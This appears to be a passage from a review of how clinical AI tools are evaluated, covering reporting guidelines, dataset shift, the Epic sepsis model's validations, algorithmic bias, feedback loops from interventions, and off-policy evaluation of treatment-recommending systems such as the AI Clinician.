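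TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item list covering why researchers did a prediction study, how they did it and what they found. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) serves a similar purpose for diagnostic tests. It calls for details that older guidance left out, including where the data came from, how researchers divided them, which version of the software they ran and how they turned its output into a diagnosis.

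QUADAS-AI was due to be finished by the end of 2024, according to its protocol, *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI* (2024), but Kachmar and colleagues could find no final version almost two years later. Published reviews still report using it, and they disagree about what it contains. *Deep learning for early diagnosis of uveal melanoma* lists five areas of assessment, while *Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning and Radiomics in Extracranial Carotid Plaque Detection* lists four. Readers who see "assessed with QUADAS-AI" should therefore check what the reviewers did.

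QUADAS-3 is finished and covers AI along with other tests. Reviewers first describe the ideal study for their question, then judge how far the real one falls short. They rate each accuracy figure separately (*Quadas-3*, 2026), whereas with the previous version they rated the study as a whole. This suits AI papers because one paper may report both a sound result from an outside hospital and a dubious one from the developers' own data.

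### How often studies and reviews meet them

Compliance with reporting guidelines has been poor, although the percentages depend a lot on who does the scoring. In *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026) checked 53 studies that had all reported an external validation and so were probably better than most. The machine-learning models met 28.4% of the TRIPOD+AI items on average, and conventional statistical models met 38.1% of the items in the older TRIPOD list. None of the studies fully reported a sample-size calculation. The comparison is rather harsh on machine learning, because all 53 studies were published before TRIPOD+AI existed. The scoring was also strict, since a study got credit for an item only if it covered every part of it.

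Other audits found higher adherence. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* found average adherence to TRIPOD+AI of 60% among 28 studies of cancer patients. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* found 71% adherence to CLAIM, a checklist for medical imaging, among 34 studies. Auditors have lacked a common way to score adherence, and *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) is an attempt to provide one.

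An average can also hide which items are missing. Authors nearly always describe the background and aims of their work, and these count as much towards the total as the items that would expose a weak result. In the radiotherapy review, only 11 of the 34 studies had an external validation and only 7 explained how they handled missing data. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* covers 75 studies of sepsis patients. Of these, 64 had an extractable AUROC or equivalent, but only 38 reported calibration and 37 reported net benefit or another measure of clinical usefulness. Only three tested a model on patients as they arrived.

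Clinicians who read only the abstract learn even less. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* describes an audit of abstracts on joint replacement. None met all four of the TRIPOD+AI criteria examined, and fewer than one in five gave a confidence interval, the range that shows how imprecise a result is.

Systematic reviews should catch these faults before they reach a guideline, but many don't look for them. *Artificial intelligence in clinical medicine* (Morone, De Angelis and colleagues, 2025) examined 161 reviews of medical AI. About half assessed the risk of bias, and only about one in five used a tool with questions specific to AI. This may be partly because few suitable tools existed. *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies* (Cabello, Ruiz Garcia and colleagues, 2025) found 46 checklists up to April 2024, of which 26 were reporting guides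 and only two were designed specifically to judge risk of bias.

Better tools for assessing bias help only if studies report enough detail for reviewers to apply them. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of PROBAST partly because so few of its studies described their thresholds or their safeguards against leakage that ratings from the new version would mostly have reflected missing information. Reviewers' judgements also vary. Kachmar and colleagues compare two reviews of software that detects tooth decay. One rated 11 of 42 studies at low risk of bias in every area, and the other rated 19 of 23 at low risk. The reviews covered different studies and used different versions of the bias assessment tool, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the reviewers' judgements.

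### What a good accuracy study can establish

Researchers can avoid most of these faults by enrolling everyone who comes to a clinic with the suspected condition, checking them all against the same reference standard, and fixing the software and its threshold before seeing any results. If they also keep every test patient out of the training data, the study can establish how often the tool is right among similar patients, and how many missed cases and false alarms a similar clinic should expect. Testing two tools on the same scans can show which is more accurate. An accuracy study can also save the cost of a trial, because software that can't find a disease in stored scans is unlikely to help anyone find it in a clinic.

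The main obstacle to testing a tool on a realistic mix of patients is the number required. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, researchers need about 140 people who have the disease. That means enrolling about 700 patients at a specialist clinic where one in five has the disease, or about 14,000 in a screening programme where one in a hundred does. Pulling 140 known cases and 140 healthy controls from an archive is far quicker and cheaper, which probably explains why so many teams still do it.

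## Why performance changes between hospitals and patient groups

Even a sound accuracy study describes a tool's performance only on patients like those who took part. Another hospital may treat sicker people, use different scanners or order blood tests at different times. These are all forms of dataset shift, but they affect different performance measures and need different fixes.

### Three kinds of dataset shift

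The most familiar difference is in the mix of patients. In the earlier example, a flagged patient had a 69% chance of being ill in the specialist clinic but only an 8% chance in the screening programme. A tool built in the clinic would greatly overestimate risk in screening, even if the disease looked the same there and the AUROC didn't change. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for finding early cancer in the gullet, calls this prevalence shift. The remedy is to recalibrate the tool and reconsider its decision threshold.

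*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) argues that a new mix of patients affects forecasts and diagnoses differently. A diagnostic tool infers a cause from its effects, such as chest pain, while a forecasting tool usually predicts a later event from its causes, such as age and cholesterol. If a 70-year-old smoker has the same risk of a heart attack wherever he is treated, a forecast stays well calibrated in a hospital that sees more such patients. Its AUROC changes, though, because patients with similar risks are hard to rank. A lower AUROC at a new hospital is therefore no great worry for a forecasting tool, but a loss of calibration deserves investigation. For a diagnostic tool, a lower AUROC deserves investigation and a loss of calibration is no great worry.

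Van Amsterdam checked this against 1,170 published validations of cardiovascular models, and the AUROCs of forecasting models did vary more than those of diagnostic models. Only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, so the theory's claim about them is almost untested. The theory also assumes that ill people show equally clear signs of disease everywhere. Screening tends to find earlier disease, which is harder to see, so the AUROC falls as well.

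Equipment and recording habits also differ, as the Toronto team found when a change of image format ruined the performance of its tool for reading kidney images. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Newer tests pick up much smaller amounts, so a "detectable" level can now be much lower than before. If a tool relies on one blood test and a new machine reads 10% higher for everyone, the tool still ranks patients in the same order and its AUROC is unchanged, but its predicted risks are wrong. If only some patients are tested on the new machine, the order changes too.

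Hospitals may also differ in how they set the reference standard, the answers a tool is judged against. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) considers software that outlines damaged areas in brain scans. The software could appear to do worse at a new hospital merely because the radiologists there draw the reference outlines differently.

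Finally, the relation between signs and disease can change. COVID-19 caused fevers unrelated to bacterial sepsis, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Some of the rise came from cancelled operations, which left sicker patients on the wards, but the number of alerts also rose by 43% while patient numbers fell by 35%. The study didn't measure how many of the alerts were correct.

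Recalibration can't restore the value of a sign that has stopped distinguishing ill people from healthy ones. Developers have to retrain the model, or hospitals have to stop using it.

| What changes | Calibration | Positive predictive value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are ill (diagnosis) | Disturbed | Disturbed | Stable |
| Mix of risk factors (forecasts) | Stable | Disturbed | Disturbed |
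| Equipment or recording habits | Disturbed | Disturbed | Stable only if the patients keep their order |
| Relation between signs and disease | Disturbed | Disturbed | Usually disturbed |

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, released its sepsis model in 2018. The software scored each patient's risk of developing sepsis from 0 to 100, recalculated the score every 15 to 20 minutes, and alerted staff when it reached a threshold chosen by the hospital. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. The company had built the model on data from three health care organisations and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

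*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors had treated most of them promptly anyway. Of the 6,971 flagged patients, 183, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

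The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came partly from the reference standard, because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called this method imprecise but accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own terms.

Measured performance depended even more on when the scores were taken. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The strictest analysis also excluded scores from after staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, all signs that staff suspected sepsis.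 The AUROC was then 0.47, no better than chance, and sensitivity was 20%.

In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it was probably reacting partly to the doctors' own suspicions. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used no orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Much of the problem seems to be that little information is available early in a hospital stay.

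An Epic spokesperson replied, in Becker's Hospital Review, that other organisations had published evidence that the model benefits patients. The main such study found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after an alert was introduced. But it compared the periods before and after the alert, and staff who are watching for sepsis find milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if no deaths are prevented.

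Performance also varied a lot between hospitals. Patel and colleagues report that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network. The two lowest figures came from the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick.

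### The revised version

These figures describe the first version. Epic released a second version in 2022. It was built with a different statistical method and a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. The researchers ran both versions on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems, and the second performed better at all four.

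Two other studies tested the second version silently. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a copy retrained on about 250,000 visits to Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard copy at three hospitals around Boston.

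| Version and study | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| First, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Second, the same four, tuned locally | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Second, Mass General Brigham, trained locally | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| Second, Boston area, not tuned | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The second version also seems to depend less on treatment that has already begun. Dutta and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy when they excluded scores generated after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. But the AUROC fell substantially, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they excluded scores generated after the first lactate test. In Kamran's study, a lactate test was the most common first sign that staff suspected sepsis.

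False alarms remain a problem. The figures in the table are based on the highest score in each patient's stay, but staff receive alerts one at a time. When Tuttle and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The locally tuned copies at the four health systems did better on a similar test, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Tuning may explain part of the difference, although the two studies calculated the AUROC differently.

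The results for the four health systems also leave out some of the hardest cases. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory in Georgia and 30% at Michigan. The difference is partly due to how quickly each hospital draws and processes blood, which therefore affects which patients the tool can help.

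### Good averages and poor results

A single figure for a whole hospital can hide large differences between its patients. Tuttle and colleagues broke down their results by age, with the alert level at 25 for everyone:

| Age | Stays with sepsis | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 of 7,647 | 0.87 | 35% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 of 16,485 | 0.86 | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 550 of 7,808 | 0.75 | 67% | 68% |
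| All patients | 1,049 of 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 88% |

Nearly a third of patients over 69 without sepsis set off an alarm. This age group had only a quarter of the stays but about three-fifths of the false alarms. Among the youngest patients, the software detected only 35% of the 54 sepsis cases, and with so few cases the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half. Checking AUROC by age group would not have revealed this problem, because the youngest patients had the highest AUROC. A lower alert threshold could help young patients, but no threshold will work very well for the oldest, because the scores separate patients with sepsis from those without it less clearly in that group.

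A tool can fail a group of patients because its training data included too few of them. A model trained on few patients with dark skin, or few young people with sepsis, is unlikely to learn what illness looks like in those patients. A test with enough patients from the group will reveal the weakness, and training on more examples usually reduces it.

Even when a group is well represented in the training data, the label can be biased if the outcome the model learns to predict means something different for members of that group. This is harder to detect than underrepresentation because a test that uses the same label will still show good results. More data of the same kind makes the model better at reproducing the bias.

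*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the standard example. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. It predicted each patient's future health care costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. The researchers compared its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients had lower health care costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care, so the algorithm rated them as needing less help.

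Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 18% to 47%. Using the same data and patients, the researchers worked with the manufacturer to change only the label the model was trained to predict. The new label combined health with cost, and it reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

In imaging, the usual concern is underdiagnosis, where software reports an ill person's scan as clear. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that learn from X-rays and their written reports. Across five collections of chest X-rays, the models underdiagnosed groups such as women and Black patients more than board-certified radiologists did, and they underdiagnosed Black women at even higher rates.

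It is hard to say whether missing data or biased labels cause such gaps. In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues reported a similar pattern in older chest X-ray software. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in 2022 that the labels in the X-ray collections may be less accurate for some groups, and that the groups differ in other ways, such as how ill they are. Either problem could create an apparent gap or hide a real one. Finding the cause would require a reference standard that doesn't depend on the original X-ray report, such as a later CT scan for every patient, and few collections have one.

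Wong and colleagues found no sign that the second Epic sepsis model did disproportionately badly for any racial group, but the same doubt applies to this result. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff took cultures and gave antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the results may not show the cases the software missed in that group.

### Validation before release or at every hospital

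Researchers disagree about how to protect patients from these failures. Some want developers to test a tool at many varied hospitals before selling it. Others want each hospital to test the tool repeatedly on its own patients, as Youssef, Pencina and colleagues propose in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023).

The first Epic model is a good argument for testing before release. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it before the Michigan study appeared, and testing it at ten outside hospitals first would probably have revealed the problem. Broad testing also provides enough patients to study small groups, and it can show what kind of hospital a tool suits, as the comparison of nine hospitals did. But the test sites have to differ. Van Amsterdam points out that if both AUROC and calibration stay the same at every site, the sites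 may have been too alike to test the tool.

But a hospital can't tell from a good average across other hospitals how well a tool will work on its own patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second Epic model, Michigan needed an alert level of 14 and Emory needed 37, and neither could have found its level from the other's results. A retrained copy is also partly a new model, which nobody has tested until the hospital does. Results go out of date too. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates that a sepsis model built on intensive-care records from 2008–2010 would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms per 100 patients by 2017–2019.

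A useful local test needs the following data:

- every score and the time of it, including those of patients who never set off an alert
- the times of relevant tests and treatments, to show whether the tool was ahead of the staff
- a reference standard for all patients, with doctors reviewing a sample to check it
- age, sex, ethnicity and ward, along with the software version and any change of equipment

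Finlayson and colleagues suggest collecting these while the tool runs silently. Finding enough ill patients is harder. Measuring a sensitivity of 60% to within five percentage points takes about 370 sepsis cases, or about 11,000 hospital stays at the rate Tuttle and colleagues found. Their three hospitals would see that many in a month. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 cases between them in five and a half months. At that rate, each would need more than three years on average, and the software or the patients may have changed by then. Even the Boston-area hospitals would need almost a year and a half to get 370 cases among patients under 34.

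Shortages of staff and money also limit local validation. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, found that 61% of American hospitals using predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked for bias. Richer hospitals were more likely to run these checks. Relying on local validation alone would therefore leave patients at poorer hospitals with the least protection.

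The sepsis evidence supports requiring both broad and local testing. Broad testing can establish whether a tool is worth buying and whether it fails particular patient groups, which few hospitals could find out alone. A hospital needs local data to set the alert level and find out how many false alarms its staff will face. Small hospitals could pool their records with similar neighbours, but the nine-hospital results show that hospitals in the same network aren't necessarily similar.

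## Judging forecasts and treatment advice when care changes the outcome

A hospital that tests a diagnostic tool on its own patients can usually find out who was ill, because the tumour was either present or absent on the day of the scan. A forecast is about something that hasn't happened yet, and staff who see the forecast may act to prevent the event. The recorded outcome then depends partly on the forecast. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) contrasts predictions of rain with predictions of oil prices. Predicting rain doesn't affect the weather, but predicting higher oil prices makes people buy at once, which pushes up the price.

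### When a useful tool looks wrong

Suppose a tool flags 100 patients and correctly gives each a 30% risk of a dangerous fall in blood pressure, so that 30 of them would have one without extra treatment. Staff treat all 100, the treatment halves the risk, and only 15 have one. Compared with these outcomes, the forecasts look twice as high as they should be, even though the tool helped prevent 15 events. More effective treatment would make the tool look even less accurate, and a hospital might well switch it off.

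Retraining the tool on these records can do more damage. The new version estimates such patients' risk at 15%. If staff treat only people above 20%, they will leave the next 100 such patients untreated, and 30 will have the event. Retraining on those results restores the 30% estimate, and the cycle repeats.

Staff might instead respond gradually, treating everyone with a score of 30% and proportionally fewer people at lower scores. After several retrainings, the score settles at 20%. Two-thirds of the patients get treatment and 20 in every 100 have the event, so the tool looks perfectly calibrated. But 20% is neither the risk without treatment (30%) nor the risk with it (15%), and five more people in every 100 have the event than if staff treated everyone. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, proved that repeated retraining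 can make a score either swing between two values or settle on one that matches the event rate it leads to. Their proof assumes that each new model fits its data perfectly and that staff always respond to a given score in the same way.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) used simulations based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions to estimate the size of the problem. They changed the recorded outcome for some correctly flagged patients, as if a warning had saved them, and then retrained the model. With sensitivity held at 90%, a model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. An earlier version, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), reports that specificity fell from 44% to 27% even when only one correct warning in 20 prevented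 a death. Hospitals rarely know how often their own warnings prevent deaths, so the real loss is hard to predict.

Using one tool can also spoil the data for another. In the simulation, using a model that warned of kidney injury reduced the specificity of a later model for predicting death by 8% to 15%, because preventing kidney injuries had also prevented some deaths.

### When a harmful tool looks right

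Suppose a tool predicts that 100 patients will die, and staff withhold intensive care because they think it would be futile. Only 5 survive, but 40 would have survived with treatment. The tool appears to be right 95% of the time, and its apparent successes include the 35 people whom treatment would have saved. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Here, 60 of the 95 patients who died would have died even with treatment, but all 95 records look alike, so staff can't tell from them which deaths were avoidable.

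Retraining the model then strengthens the error. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood when the lungs fail. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, and a model estimates a 9% chance for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. None of these patients gets ECMO and they all die, so the retrained model estimates their chance at 0%. If ECMO later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital would not learn this from its own records.

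Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that tools of this kind can pass the usual accuracy checks. They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with a good predicted outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

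In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 20 without it. The new policy causes 20 extra deaths in the fast-growing group. These deaths widen the survival gap between the groups, so the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

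The general result covers a deliberately simple situation. A single yes-or-no characteristic divides the patients into two groups, whose relative sizes stay the same. The hospital used to treat everyone or nobody, and with the model it treats only one group. Any change in the AUROC must then come from the group whose treatment changed, so its direction shows whether those patients gained or lost:

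| Whom the hospital treats with the model | Whom it treated before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

Few hospitals fit these assumptions, because doctors usually treat some patients already, and for many different reasons. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using the table only to look back at tools that went into use without a proper evaluation. The warning still holds, because one realistic counterexample is enough to show that a high AUROC after release doesn't prove a tool safe. Their numerical experiments produced harmful models with a rising AUROC even when treatment effects were moderate.

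They also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after its release, using it did not change patients' outcomes. Either everyone got the same treatment as before, or treatment changed only for people on whom it had no effect. A loss of calibration after release still needs investigating, but it may have happened because the tool is helping patients.

### Usual care and the alternatives

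Past treatment can distort a model before anyone uses it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to identify pneumonia patients at low enough risk to be treated at home. One model learned from patient records that people with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which cut their risk of dying below that of other patients. Using the model to send them home would have denied them that care.

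Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. The researchers noticed it only because this model consisted of readable rules. Their neural networks were more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for a conventional statistical model. The researchers still rejected the networks because they had presumably learned the asthma pattern too and might have learned others that nobody could see.

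Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, perhaps because they too led to earlier or more intensive care. An expert can delete rules as absurd as these, but it is much harder to notice when good treatment has made a very dangerous condition look only moderately dangerous.

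The pneumonia model estimated what would happen to a patient under usual care. To decide where to treat a patient, doctors needed to know what would happen at home and what would happen in hospital. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The risks of risk assessment*, argue that people often mistake one kind of estimate for the other. A forecast under usual care can help plan how many beds a ward will need, but doctors can't tell from it whether changing a patient's care would help.

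QRISK3, a successor to the heart-risk formula QRISK2, has the same weakness. British doctors use it to decide who should start taking statins, so it should ideally estimate each person's risk without statins. But some of the people whose data were used to build it started statins during the follow-up period, and the developers ignored this. A patient's score may therefore be low partly because similar people took statins, and the doctor may then decide not to prescribe them.

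### Why past treatment can't serve as the answer key

It might seem easy to find out what each treatment does by comparing the patients who had it with those who didn't. But doctors give more treatment to sicker people, so treated patients often do worse even when the treatment works. Researchers call this confounding by indication. In the following invented example, a treatment cuts deaths by a quarter among both severely and mildly ill patients, and doctors give it mostly to the severely ill:

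| | Deaths with treatment | Deaths without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 120 of 400 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 6 of 100 (6%) | 32 of 400 (8%) |
| All patients | 126 of 500 (25%) | 72 of 500 (14%) |

Software trained on these records without data on how ill each patient was would advise against the treatment. Testing it on other records from the same doctors would seem to confirm the advice, because untreated patients died less often.

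Van Geloven and colleagues found a real example in PREDICT, a model of heart disease and stroke risk built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 15%. Changing the entry for medication to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 11%. People on the medication are more likely to have a history of high blood pressure, which the model doesn't include, so the lower figure doesn't mean she should stop taking it. Building a model only from people who don't take the medication wouldn't solve the problem, because they are a healthier group than hers.

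Some developers measure how often a tool's advice matches what doctors chose, instead of measuring patient outcomes. Several such studies tested IBM's Watson for Oncology, which suggested cancer treatments. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, compared it with a panel of specialists in Bengaluru, India, and reported agreement on 93% of 638 breast cancers. They counted a match if Watson had recommended the panel's choice or listed it for consideration. The panel also reconsidered only the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson, without seeing Watson's answers, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

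Even a fair comparison would not have shown whether patients would do better with Watson's advice. Suppose doctors choose the better of two treatments for 80% of patients. Software that always chose the better treatment would agree with them 80% of the time, while software that copied all their choices, including the mistakes, would agree 100% of the time. High agreement is some reassurance that a tool isn't giving bizarre advice, but it can't identify a tool that improves on current practice. Researchers still report it, partly because they have no better measure. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) lists agreement with clinicians among its measures and explains that its method was not tested on live patients.

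### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) introduced the AI Clinician, the best-known attempt to learn better treatment from old records. The system uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions tend to lead to a reward, in this case survival for 90 days. Every four hours, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states, based on measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. It then recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels.

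The developers trained it on records from one American hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 others. On a scale from −100 to 100, they estimated the value of its treatment choices at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors'. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. This second finding is weak evidence, because doctors may depart from typical doses when a patient is unusually ill in ways the records don't capture.

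The estimated values came from off-policy evaluation, which *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) defines as judging one way of choosing treatments with data collected under another. The AI Clinician's developers used a version called weighted importance sampling, which gives the most weight to patients whose doctors did what the software would have done, and little or none to the rest. Close matches are scarce because each patient's care involves many decisions. If doctors and software agreed on each decision 80% of the time, independently of the other decisions, they would agree on all 14 decisions in a stay for only about 4% of patients. The estimate would then depend heavily on those few patients, who may not be typical.

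In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) scored a policy of never giving any fluid or vasopressors. It scored better than the doctors in most of their runs, even though nobody thinks that sepsis patients should go without both. The policy scored well because the only patients whose treatment matched it were those healthy enough to need neither.

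The developers accepted this explanation in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), but denied that it undermined their result. They pointed out that the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave, so it can't simply be favouring untreated patients. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. These are fair reasons not to treat the critique as a replication. But the method had still given a dangerous policy a high score, and the AI Clinician could have other biases even if it doesn't have that one.

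The reply also shows how little evidence there was for some of the advice. In 237 of the 750 states, nearly a third, 5% or fewer of the patients had received the recommended treatment. The developers said the software was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses to patients directly and called for tests on live patients first.

Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used weighted importance sampling to test a newer recommender on 6,928 patients. The recommender scored better than the doctors overall, but not in complex cases, such as those in which the reasonable treatments varied widely. Five sepsis experts then rated every possible treatment for six complex written cases. By their ratings, always following the software would have given an optimal decision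 31.8% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians working without it. Expert ratings are opinions, but they don't depend on which patients past doctors chose to treat.

Software that departs from what doctors did is harder to evaluate because it soon recommends treatments for which there are few or no records, but software that stays close to past practice can't improve on it much. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) tries a compromise. A language model trained on doctors' choices proposes several treatments, and a second program selects the one with the best estimated long-term result, though that estimate still comes from old records. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025), a study of advice on taking patients off heart pumps, judged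 importance sampling too unreliable for its data and used simulated patients instead. Its results therefore depend on how realistically it simulated the effects of treatments that real patients seldom received.

### What helps, and where it fails

The easiest improvement is for developers to state which treatment a forecast assumes. "Ten-year risk if you don't start statins" differs from "ten-year risk under the care typical in 2010", and a doctor deciding whether to prescribe needs the first. Van Geloven and colleagues want this added to reporting guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI. A clear label helps doctors avoid misusing a forecast, but the forecast can still be wrong. "Usual care" is also hard to define, since it differs between hospitals and changes over time.

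Causal methods try to estimate the risk under each treatment from existing records. In the invented example above, comparing treated with untreated patients separately among the severely ill and the mildly ill shows that the treatment works. Statistical methods can adjust for dozens of characteristics at once. They fail if doctors chose treatments based on something nobody recorded, such as how ill a patient looked, and the data alone can't show whether they did. They also provide little information about the effects of a treatment that similar patients never received.

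Checking such a model is also hard because nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes a method that estimates when treated people would have had the event without treatment, then scores the forecasts against those estimates. If the forecasts and the estimates share a wrong assumption, the model can look accurate when it isn't.

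Data from randomised trials of the treatment avoid confounding because patients were assigned to it at random. But these trials are often too small to give reliable forecasts for individuals, and they tend to exclude the older and sicker patients about whom doctors are most uncertain.

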